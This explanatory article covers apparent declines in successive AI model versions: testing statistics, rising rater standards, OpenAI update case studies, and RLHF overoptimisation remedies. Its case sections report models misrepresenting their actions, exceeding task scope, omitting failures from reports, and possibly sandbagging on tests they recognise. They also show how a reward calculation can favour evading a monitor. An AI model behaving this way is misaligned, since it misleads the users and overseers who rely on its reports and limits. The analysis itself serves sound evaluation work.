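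Even an unchanged test can mislead if it doesn't measure what people think it does. In 2023, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found large differences on several tasks. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the paper had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability.

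One of the tests asked whether numbers were prime, and all the numbers were. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always answered no, so accuracy fell sharply. But on a test of 500 primes, a model that always answers yes scores 100 per cent and one that always answers no scores zero, even if neither can recognise a prime. With 250 primes and 250 non-primes, both would score 50 per cent.

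Another test checked whether code ran exactly as the model wrote it. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Removing the marks before running the code would have shown whether the code itself had got worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction doesn't make the change harmless. A company whose software fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have had a real failure, though an instruction or a few lines of software could fix it. The 2023 paper also showed that a model could change considerably in three months while keeping the same name.

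### Could the difference be chance?

Suppose an assistant succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks, and a million people each give it ten tasks in a week. About 33,000 of them will see at least half their tasks fail through bad luck alone. Some will remember a better week and conclude that the company has changed the model.

Tests are also subject to luck. Suppose the old version of a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80 per cent, and the new one answers 380, or 76 per cent. To judge whether the fall is real, one can divide it by the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. If each version had answered its own random set of 500 questions, this would give

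z = (0.80 − 0.76) / √(0.78 · 0.22 · (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.5

where 0.78 is the two versions' combined success rate and 0.22 the failure rate. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 13 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly require less than 5 per cent, which corresponds to a z of about 2.

The same scores can be much stronger evidence if both versions answered the same questions.

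| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

On 440 of the questions the two versions did equally well or equally badly, so only the other 60 help to show which is better. If the versions were equally good, those 60 should split about evenly. Instead, the new version lost 40 and gained 20, which gives

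z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Testing both versions on the same questions helps because successive versions usually get the same ones wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about 96 losses and 76 gains, and z would again be about 1.5.

Detecting a small decline requires a larger test. If the score fell by three points and 60 answers changed, z would be 1.9, just short of the usual threshold. With four times as many questions and the same proportions, it would be 3.9. A model's output is also partly random, so the same version may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Running each question several times reduces this noise, but the test still needs many different questions.

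The more subjects a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to decline by chance. Suppose a developer tests 20 subjects, such as law, fiction and chemistry, and reports a decline wherever chance would produce such a large fall at most 5 per cent of the time. If the model has not changed, the developer will still report one false decline on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false decline is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

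One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 20, which means requiring a z of about 2.8 in each domain. The fall from 80 to 76 per cent would no longer count, even with the same questions. A stricter threshold also misses more real declines, so it may be better to use the first test to find domains that may have declined and then test those again with new questions.

### Have users become harder to please?

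People may also judge an unchanged model more harshly as they get used to better ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026; a different Chen from the one in the 2023 dispute) looked for this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Visitors to the site could choose a winner, call a tie, or vote that both answers were bad. The researchers kept only contests between fixed model versions, which left 1,260,967 votes on 106 models from May 2023 to August 2024.

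They then measured how votes on the same pair of models changed over time. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1 per cent of the total, and for a given pair their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

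In 2024 "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Visitors could still tell the models apart as well as before, but they more often found neither answer good enough.

The researchers repeated the calculation on different groups of votes to test other explanations.

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes, in points |
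|---|---|
| All contests between fixed versions | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Pairs of models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 |
| The same voters, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise remained when the same voters were followed over time, so harsher people joining the site cannot have been the only cause. Later newcomers did also have higher standards than earlier ones, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

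Harder questions could still explain part of the rise. The data include labels for each prompt's difficulty but not its text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical prompts. Someone who learned to ask more demanding questions in ways the labels missed would look like a harsher judge. Changes on the servers running the models may also have contributed. Only 8 of the 40 models tested passed a strict test of stable answer length, and the rise was smaller but still clear when both models in a pair had passed.

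Chen and colleagues also show how to correct for the trend. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 seemed to get significantly worse when considered alone. Subtracting the monthly changes measured in contests between other models reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This doesn't show whether standards rose or questions got harder, but the correction works in either case because both would affect all the models. If rejections of one model rise by eight points while rejections of unchanged models rise by seven, only one point is left to explain.

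These results don't show how much rising standards contributed to complaints in 2026, because the votes end in August 2024 and come from people who chose to compare models on a public website, not from paying customers. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat growing dissatisfaction as proof that a company has secretly changed its model.

Rising standards are a poor explanation for a sudden wave of complaints, since 1.71 points a month is only about 0.4 points a week. They also would not explain a preference for the old version in a blind side-by-side comparison, because each person applies the same standard to both versions' answers. Complaints can be correct even when standards are rising, as Claude Code's users found.

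### Designing a fair comparison

A law firm that suspects a new model is worse than its predecessor at reviewing contracts should test dated snapshots of both with the same system prompt, reasoning effort, tools and length limit. The best settings may differ between versions, so the firm could also test each model with the settings its developer recommends. If the new version does worse only with the old settings, the firm may just need to change them.

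The firm should write fresh questions and keep them private, because either version may have seen published ones in training. It also needs enough questions to detect the smallest decline it would care about. Lawyers should then compare the two versions' answers to each question in random order, without knowing which version wrote which. Chen and colleagues recommend asking evaluators both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. The comparison is less sensitive to changing standards, and the acceptability question shows whether the better answer is good enough to use.

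Wen and colleagues found that people with little time or knowledge often approve convincing wrong answers, so experts are worth the cost. Blinding can still fail, because a lawyer who has used both versions may recognise their styles.

To find out whether the model has become worse in general or only at contracts, the firm would need to test it in other domains, such as fiction, coding and medical questions, each with its own expert judges. It should choose these before seeing any results and retest any apparent decline on new questions. It should also save the old version's answers, because AI companies eventually retire old versions and the firm could not collect the answers after that.

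## What do successive versions of the same model show?

Few people outside the AI companies run comparisons as careful as the law firm's. Most public information about how versions differ comes from the companies' own test results, remarks by their executives, and reviews by people who tried the models at work. These sources record several declines in OpenAI's models but seldom show what caused them.

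The table covers five cases that came after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The last column sorts them into overoptimisation, collateral loss and neglect.

| Model and comparison | What OpenAI emphasised | What improved | What got worse | Who reported the decline | Likely kind of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, against GPT-4.5 | Reasoning, coding, office work | Spreadsheets, presentations and code, according to OpenAI | Writing | Users, then OpenAI's chief executive | Neglect; OpenAI stated the cause |
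| GPT-5.6 Sol of August 2026, against GPT-5.5 Instant | Factual accuracy | Factual accuracy, health answers | Simulated conversations about self-harm | OpenAI | Collateral loss, if real; cause unknown |
| GPT-6 Luna of 29 October 2026, against the version of 7 October | Shorter, less flattering answers | Brevity | Factual accuracy, health answers | OpenAI | Collateral loss; cause inferred |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, against earlier versions | Finishing long tasks alone | Persistence | Honesty about its actions, staying within the task | OpenAI | Overoptimisation; cause inferred |
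| GPT-6.2 Astra, against GPT-6 Astra | Hard problems at low cost | Science | Writing, according to some; reporting of obstacles | Reviewers and OpenAI | Uncertain |

### GPT-5.2's writing

At a developer town hall in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

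Altman was in a position to know where the effort went, but he didn't say how OpenAI had measured the writing or whether training on code had also damaged it. Suppose editors would give GPT-4.5's prose 70 out of 100 and GPT-5.2's 60. GPT-5.2 may have begun its post-training at 60 and stayed there through neglect, or begun at 70 and lost ten points as a side effect of learning to code. Readers would notice the same difference either way. Only OpenAI could find out which happened, by testing copies of GPT-5.2 from before and after its training on code.

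GPT-4.5 is also a demanding comparison for GPT-5.2's writing. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 for natural conversation and help with writing when it launched the model in February 2025, whereas it promoted GPT-5.2 for spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 came out between the two, so the writing may have declined before GPT-5.2.

Mehul Gupta, a data scientist, made a more serious complaint. Wilkins quotes his review in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*. Gupta noticed a flatter tone but also mistakes with contracts and other messy documents, and he wrote that the model forgot earlier details and contradicted itself. OpenAI had set out to improve this kind of professional work. If his experience was typical, GPT-5.2 improved on office benchmarks while getting worse at real office work, which would be overoptimisation. One reviewer's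 impressions can't establish that, though.

Altman hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5, and he expected the future to be mostly general-purpose models that also write well. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, now recommends GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding reasoning, coding and professional work, and a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for "clear, natural writing", among other things. Terra came out on 26 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's launch post for Astra had also quoted a customer who praised that model's writing. These are sales descriptions without scores, so they don't show whether any newer model writes as well as GPT-4.5.

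### Shorter answers with fewer errors

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports the results of safety and capability tests, including HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria for marking each answer.

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so a developer could raise the score just by making the model wordier. OpenAI therefore ran several models at different levels of wordiness, measured how much the score rose with length, and now corrects for it:

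adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 · (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the average number of characters in an answer. A model whose answers average 2,500 characters loses 2.99 points, and one whose answers average 1,500 gains 2.99 points.

| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 1,922 | 1,514 | 1,567 |
| Raw score | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.7 |
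| Adjusted score | 51.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 |

Sol's answers were a fifth shorter and scored higher both before and after the correction. Luna's raw score fell slightly, and only its corrected score rose. Calling this an improvement is still reasonable, because Luna met about as many of the criteria with 18 per cent less text.

Both models also made fewer factual errors. OpenAI had a language model with web access check answers to three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rates fell by roughly 60 per cent on all three sets. Luna's fell by over 60 per cent on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30 per cent on the other two. OpenAI's announcement of the update reported that answers with at least one error had become 62 per cent less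 common on the kind of question where Luna improved most.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna for Codex and Work, the part of ChatGPT that handles longer jobs. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that the models' answers in technical conversations were again slightly shorter, with less jargon and fewer odd phrases. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol made about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor.

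That last comparison used conversations in which users had flagged errors, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, but not the same 20. If the test contains only the questions the old model got wrong, the old model scores zero and the new one gets about 16 of the 20 right. The bias was probably small in August, because Luna improved by about as much on the fact-heavy conversations as on the flagged ones.

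The August card also reports some declines. In simulated conversations with difficult users, Sol broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm significantly more often than GPT-5.5 Instant had. OpenAI found no such increase when it tried the model on real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Both results could be correct. Difficult conversations are rare among ordinary users, so an average across all conversations can hide an increase in the difficult ones, just as it can hide what happens to vulnerable users like those Williams and colleagues simulated.

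These releases show that a model can give shorter answers and also make fewer mistakes. OpenAI presumably improved much else between the versions, though, and those gains could hide any harm from shortening the answers. If shorter answers lowered a model's score by two points and better training raised it by four, the company would report a gain of two. The effect of shorter answers would be easier to see in an update that changed little else.

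### Three weeks in the life of GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI released something close to that in October 2026. ChatGPT's Free and Go users received GPT-6 Luna on 8 October, and on 29 October OpenAI replaced it with a version that gives briefer and less flattering answers. Infobae (2026), citing the company's addendum to the system card, reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the one it replaced on all six of OpenAI's measures. The rates were still lower than those of August's GPT-5.6 Luna.

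Scores on health questions fell as well. The August figures in the table come from the earlier card.

| Test, adjusted for length | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

Between the two October versions, the average answer shrank by about 12 per cent, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. If OpenAI used the same correction for length as in August, the raw HealthBench score fell by about 4.5 points, from about 58.5 to 54.0. Cutting 391 characters normally lowers the score by about 2.3 points, which the correction adds back. Shorter answers alone wouldn't account for the remaining 2.2 points. In August, Luna's answers had shortened by a similar amount, but its raw score fell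 by only 0.2 points.

The comparison with August is less reliable, because OpenAI warns that its tests and marking change over time and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The October answers were also about twice as long as the August ones, and the correction removes many points at that length. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Luna was already giving worse health advice than its predecessor before the update.

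The rise in factual errors probably reflects new mistakes, not just the way OpenAI counts them. In August the company used three sets of prompts to measure both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. These are probably the six measures in the addendum. The share of wrong claims can rise without any new mistakes if the model leaves out correct but unnecessary claims. For example, if an answer makes 25 claims, one of them wrong, and the model drops five correct ones, the share rises from 4 to 5 per cent. The share of answers with an error doesn't change, because the answer still contains one. All six measures in the addendum rose, so if they are the ones OpenAI used in August, the new version must have made mistakes in some answers where the old one made none.

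OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, without figures, so the exact rates are hard to determine. On MentalHealthBench, the company's test of conversations about mental health, the score fell from 51.73 for the old version to 48.68 for the new one. The new version's standard error is about 0.97. If the old version's is similar, the fall is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

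This is the clearest collateral loss among the five cases. The two versions share a name and came out three weeks apart, and the same company tested both. OpenAI set out to change the style of the answers, and their accuracy fell. The cause is still an inference, because OpenAI changed length and flattery together and may have changed other things too.

Brevity seems a more likely cause than a colder tone, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that a colder tone reduced accuracy only slightly or even improved it, while short answers contained more errors. Omitted warnings, as in Han's Korean model, would lower a health score but wouldn't explain new false statements.

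The public can see how much accuracy the model lost in the update, but not how much less flattering it became. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update had no example conversations and no comparative results on flattery.

### A model that wouldn't stop

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model could finish challenging tasks without human help and was better than earlier versions at avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up too soon. But it more often misrepresented its actions to users and went beyond what they had asked it to do, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

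Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. She told the *Journal* that when a model meets friction, a developer has to balance "staying within scope" with "avoiding laziness", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

A simple reward shows why finishing tasks might conflict with respecting permissions. Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for stopping to ask, and it reaches a step it doesn't have permission to take. Taking the step anyway earns the point. Even if the developer gives −1 point instead of 1 whenever a monitor catches such a step, breaking the rule still earns more on average than asking, as long as the monitor catches it less than half the time. Falsely reporting that the work is done can earn more in the same way.

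A much harsher penalty can make the model lazy again. Suppose the penalty is 10 points and the monitor wrongly flags one in ten permitted steps. A permitted step then earns an average of 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 10 = −0.1 points, so the model scores higher by stopping even when it is allowed to continue.

If OpenAI rewarded the model for something like finishing tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra is a case of overoptimisation, because users also want a model to respect limits and report honestly. This is an inference, since the press reports describe the model's behaviour but not its rewards. OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further by reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 versions.

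### GPT-6.2 Astra divides its users

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Altman called the models very smart but said the company still had work to do to make them "nice to work with". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected early test results and opinions on his blog, thezvi. Astra took the lead on the GDPx benchmark, with most of its gains in science-heavy fields. Several people praised its mathematics, but most of the feedback was negative.

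Some of the harshest criticism of Astra 6.2 came from Every, a media company with a team of 30 that tries new models on its own writing, coding and design. It called the model "a real step back for writing". The team also found that the model couldn't vary its designs and stopped too soon when building whole programs, and nobody who tried it switched back to it. Every had reviewed GPT-6 Astra more favourably in September, when the model produced writing that its reviewers wanted to keep. The same people had therefore used both versions, but not in a blind comparison on the same tasks, as far as the published verdict shows.

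Other users liked the prose. One found Astra "much stronger at writing clearly" than the leading Claude models, though worse in judgement, and another called its answers readable. A model can write more clearly than a competitor and still write worse than its predecessor, so this doesn't directly contradict Every. "Writing" also covers different skills, and someone who wants a proof explained may be happy with the same plain, predictable prose that an essayist rejects.

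The product may also have changed while people were forming their opinions. One user who works on mathematics said that Astra flatly refused to do what he asked at first, but became good after an update. A review from launch day and one from the following week may therefore describe different behaviour.

The complaints about coding conflict. Every saw the model stop too early, while Mowshowitz describes frequent "mission creep", where it does more than the user wanted. He suspects that it pursues whatever an AI grader would score highly. In a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, by contrast, Astra scored 37.6 per cent for alignment, compared with a previous best of 9.3, partly because it asked permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. None of these reports describes the training, so they cannot establish whether the early stopping is an overcorrection after GPT-6.1. A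 model's behaviour can also vary by task, so it may be cautious in insurance work and overeager in programming.

In the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in a separate post on thezvi, OpenAI reports that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This matters to people who delegate work to a model, because a user who reads that a program is finished, and doesn't learn that one part failed, may approve the result and find the fault much later. Training on graders' approval could naturally lead to such omissions, since an honest report of a failure tends to look worse. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when training on human approval made wrong answers harder to catch.

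The company also saw its models become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules, during development. It responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. The released version therefore reflected both the original training and the repair, and comparing released versions can't separate their effects.

Some of the biology scores fell slightly, but that may not mean the model knows less biology. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model noticed the dangerous-looking biology questions and did less well than it could have, which researchers call sandbagging.

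A new version of a model may answer fewer questions than it could when it recognises a test. Even without direct proof that this happens, the possibility complicates any comparison between versions. Suppose the old version can answer 70 per cent of the questions and always tries. The new one can answer 80 per cent, but it recognises the test half the time and then answers only half of what it could. Its score is 0.5 · 80 + 0.5 · 40, or 60 per cent, which is ten points lower than the old version's even though its ability is ten points higher. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Testers would need questions that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

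### Why the causes stay uncertain

Even identifying the model can be difficult, because OpenAI has used the same name for different versions. In August it ran two models called GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time, one from July in Codex and Work and a newer one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In the autumn it used the name GPT-6 Luna for the September model in Work and Codex and for the two October versions in chat. A developer who tests "GPT-6 Luna" through the API may not be testing the model that people on the free plan use.

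Outsiders also lack details of the training. OpenAI writes in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained the two models "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra". It does not specify which rewards it used, how much weight each one had, how much of the training concerned code or prose, or whether the models began from the same pre-trained copy as their predecessors. Without knowing the starting point, outsiders often cannot distinguish neglect from collateral loss, as with GPT-5.2.

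The most useful evidence would be snapshots that differ in only one respect. OpenAI could make them for Luna by training separate copies of the 7 October version on different sets of answers. The table gives invented percentages of answers with a factual error under three possible explanations.

| Extra training | If brevity is the cause | If the change of tone is the cause | If any extra training is the cause |
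|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On the model's ordinary answers | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| On shorter answers | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| On less flattering answers | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| On shorter, less flattering answers | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The public has only the equivalent of the top and bottom rows, which are the same under all three explanations. The middle rows would distinguish the explanations. The third explanation needs testing because, in Han's experiment, even training on the model's ordinary answers had side effects.

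A larger problem is that the cases aren't a fair sample of updates. System cards concentrate on safety and accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, includes sections on health, hallucinations, jailbreaks and deceptive reports to users. A decline in one of these areas is likely to be published, whereas a decline in the quality of a model's fiction becomes known only if enough readers complain. All five cases also come from OpenAI, but this doesn't show that its models are more prone to decline than other companies' models, because a company that tested its updates less, or published less, would seem to have fewer declines.

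## What reduces the damage, and what does it cost?

Developers have remedies for overoptimisation, collateral loss and neglect, but each has drawbacks. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

| Problem | Remedy | Model in the main test | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation | Early stopping or a KL penalty | 1.2 billion parameters | Human judgements throughout training |
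| Overoptimisation | Several reward models | Reward models of up to 3 billion | Training and running all of them |
| Overoptimisation | A cap on each reward | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | Extra training runs |
| Overoptimisation | Refreshing the reward model | 410 million | New judgements in every round |
| Collateral loss | Replaying earlier data | 175 billion (InstructGPT) | Computing power and access to the data |
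| Collateral loss | Averaging weights | 3 billion | Part of the intended gain |
| Collateral loss | Distillation | 35 billion, and several leading models of 2026 | Training and running the teachers |
| Neglect | Separate models | Commercial products | More models to maintain and choose between |

### Stopping in time

The simplest way to avoid overoptimisation is to stop training before quality falls. The developer pauses at intervals, has people judge a sample of new answers, and keeps the version they like best. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe this as simple but expensive, because it needs fresh human ratings throughout training.

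Training can stop well short of the ideal point, or somewhat past it, and still keep most of the gain. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), gives the gain in average quality, R, at distance d from the starting model. If training stops at c times the distance where the curve peaks, the model gets a share c(1 − log c) of the maximum gain, whatever α and β are. Stopping at half the ideal distance gives 85 per cent of that gain, and stopping at one and a half times the distance gives 89 per cent. A few well-spaced checks may therefore be enough. But because the curve describes average quality, a rare and serious fault could appear long before the peak.

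A KL penalty also limits how far the model moves, and it doesn't need anyone to watch the training, but it may not improve the result. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with penalties of different strengths and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it, which stopping early would also have done. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the proxy exaggerated the model's quality even more.

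By contrast, Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, although training may take more steps to reach that divergence. He doesn't report an experiment to test this, and Gao and colleagues warn that their own result may be especially sensitive to the training settings. A developer would have to test both options on their own model.

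Neither option protects abilities that nobody is measuring. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to be more helpful and less harmful. Its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse while its reward was still rising. Stopping training when the reward stopped rising would have been too late to protect those two abilities.

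### Several judges instead of one

A developer can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Suppose an off-topic answer gets 10 points from one reward model by mistake and 0 from four others. Its average is 2, so it loses to a decent answer that gets 5 from all of them. This works as long as the reward models make different mistakes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models' mistakes differ. At each of three sizes, they pre-trained five models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pre-training seed with ensembles whose members didn't.

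In one test, the reward models picked the best of many summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat those of the original model 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble of five with shared pre-training raised this to 87.3 per cent, and one with separate pre-training to 90 per cent. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the tested models' errors. Ratings from a different judge, Google's PaLM 2, also favoured the ensembles but showed more overoptimisation when the researchers used reinforcement learning.

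Ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake, because no way of averaging five scores helps if all five are too high. For example, after reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

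*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, had reported more encouraging results. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results are the better guide to what a developer can expect, because they used human comparisons rather than labels generated by a model, and looked for specific unwanted behaviours.

The best ensemble used the most computing power, because it required pre-training five models and running all of them on every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that use less, such as a single network with several small scoring parts, or one reward model made by averaging the weights of several. They do this by sharing more between the members, which probably also makes the members' mistakes more alike.

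*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes correcting a single reward model instead. The method searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, then trains the reward model to score them lower while still agreeing with the human comparisons. This should remove some undeserved high scores. It could also penalise good but unusual answers, which would be a particular problem for fiction.

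### A cap on each reward

Choosing when to stop is harder if the reward has several parts, because each part can stop being useful at a different time. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore cap each part separately. They first look for its "proxy point", the score beyond which further increases make the real goal worse. They then train the model to reach every proxy point and go no further, while staying as close as possible to the starting model. The training maximises

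−KL + Σ μᵢ · (vᵢ − cᵢ)

where vᵢ is the model's average score on reward i, cᵢ is that reward's proxy point, and μᵢ is a weight that changes during training. While the score is below the proxy point, the weight rises and training pushes harder on that reward. If the score overshoots, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

They tested this by having GPT-2 write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The best version of the method scored higher than ordinary training with a KL penalty, and it was more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the caps 10 per cent too high or too low gave worse results.

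The two rewards also affected each other's proxy points. Caps found by looking at both rewards together worked better than caps found for each alone, so a developer who adds a new reward may have to measure all the caps again.

Finding the caps took ten training runs, though the researchers also used ten runs to find good fixed weights for ordinary training. A variant that adjusted the caps during one longer run also did well. Every version needs some access to the real goal, and this experiment used an average of other automatic measures in place of human judgement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model, which is closer to how companies train assistants. It finds the proxy point several times and uses the most cautious result.

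A cap on the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have limited the flattery in GPT-4o. But the cap applies to the average score, so a model can stay below it while flattering the few users who reward flattery most. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, only 2 per cent of users were of this kind.

### Fresh judgements

A reward model becomes less reliable as the language model's answers move away from the ones it learned from. The developer can collect new judgements on the current answers, retrain the reward model, and continue. Bai and colleagues used this approach at Anthropic in 2022. Gao and colleagues calculated how much it should help. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score should be

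R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a gain of about 3.1 and four rounds give about 7.2. Each extra round helps less than the last, because the benefit grows with the logarithm of k. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 410-million-parameter language model, reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

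Training each new reward model on the judgements from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version in every round was most reliable. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model instead, it often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero.

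That result seems to conflict with Gao's formula, which assumes that each round continues from the previous one. But the formula divides a fixed distance into short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps in every round, enough to overshoot. Continuing from the previous round may work if each round stops early.

Every round requires a new set of judgements, and the amount of data for the reward model keeps growing. Restarting also discards the language model's previous training. If the judges prefer flattery, fresh judgements will only make the reward model better at predicting that preference.

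### Keeping earlier abilities

A better reward model doesn't prevent losses in abilities unrelated to the reward. One remedy is to replay earlier training data alongside the new data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Outsiders often can't do this, because companies rarely publish their pre-training data. Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA partly because its data are public. They replayed up to four times as much old data as there was new data, which took a lot more computing but still covered only about 0.01 per cent of the original data.

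They got better results on two of three benchmarks with a simpler method, which averages the model's weights from before and after the new training:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the old weights, θ₁ for the new ones, and λ for a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Setting λ to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one.

A simplified case shows why a value in between can be a good compromise. Assume the old ability is best at θ₀, the new skill is best at θ₁, and each gets worse with the square of the distance from its best point.

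| λ | Share of the new skill's gain | Share of the damage to the old ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The model halfway between the two keeps three-quarters of the gain and only a quarter of the damage. If training moved the weights in a straight line, stopping halfway would work just as well here. In Lin's experiments, however, averaging beat early stopping and nearly every other method tested. Lin and colleagues think this is because the two models rely partly on different features of the text, and the average can use both. Averaging only the lower layers, which handle more basic features such as word representations, improved both the reward and the old abilities.

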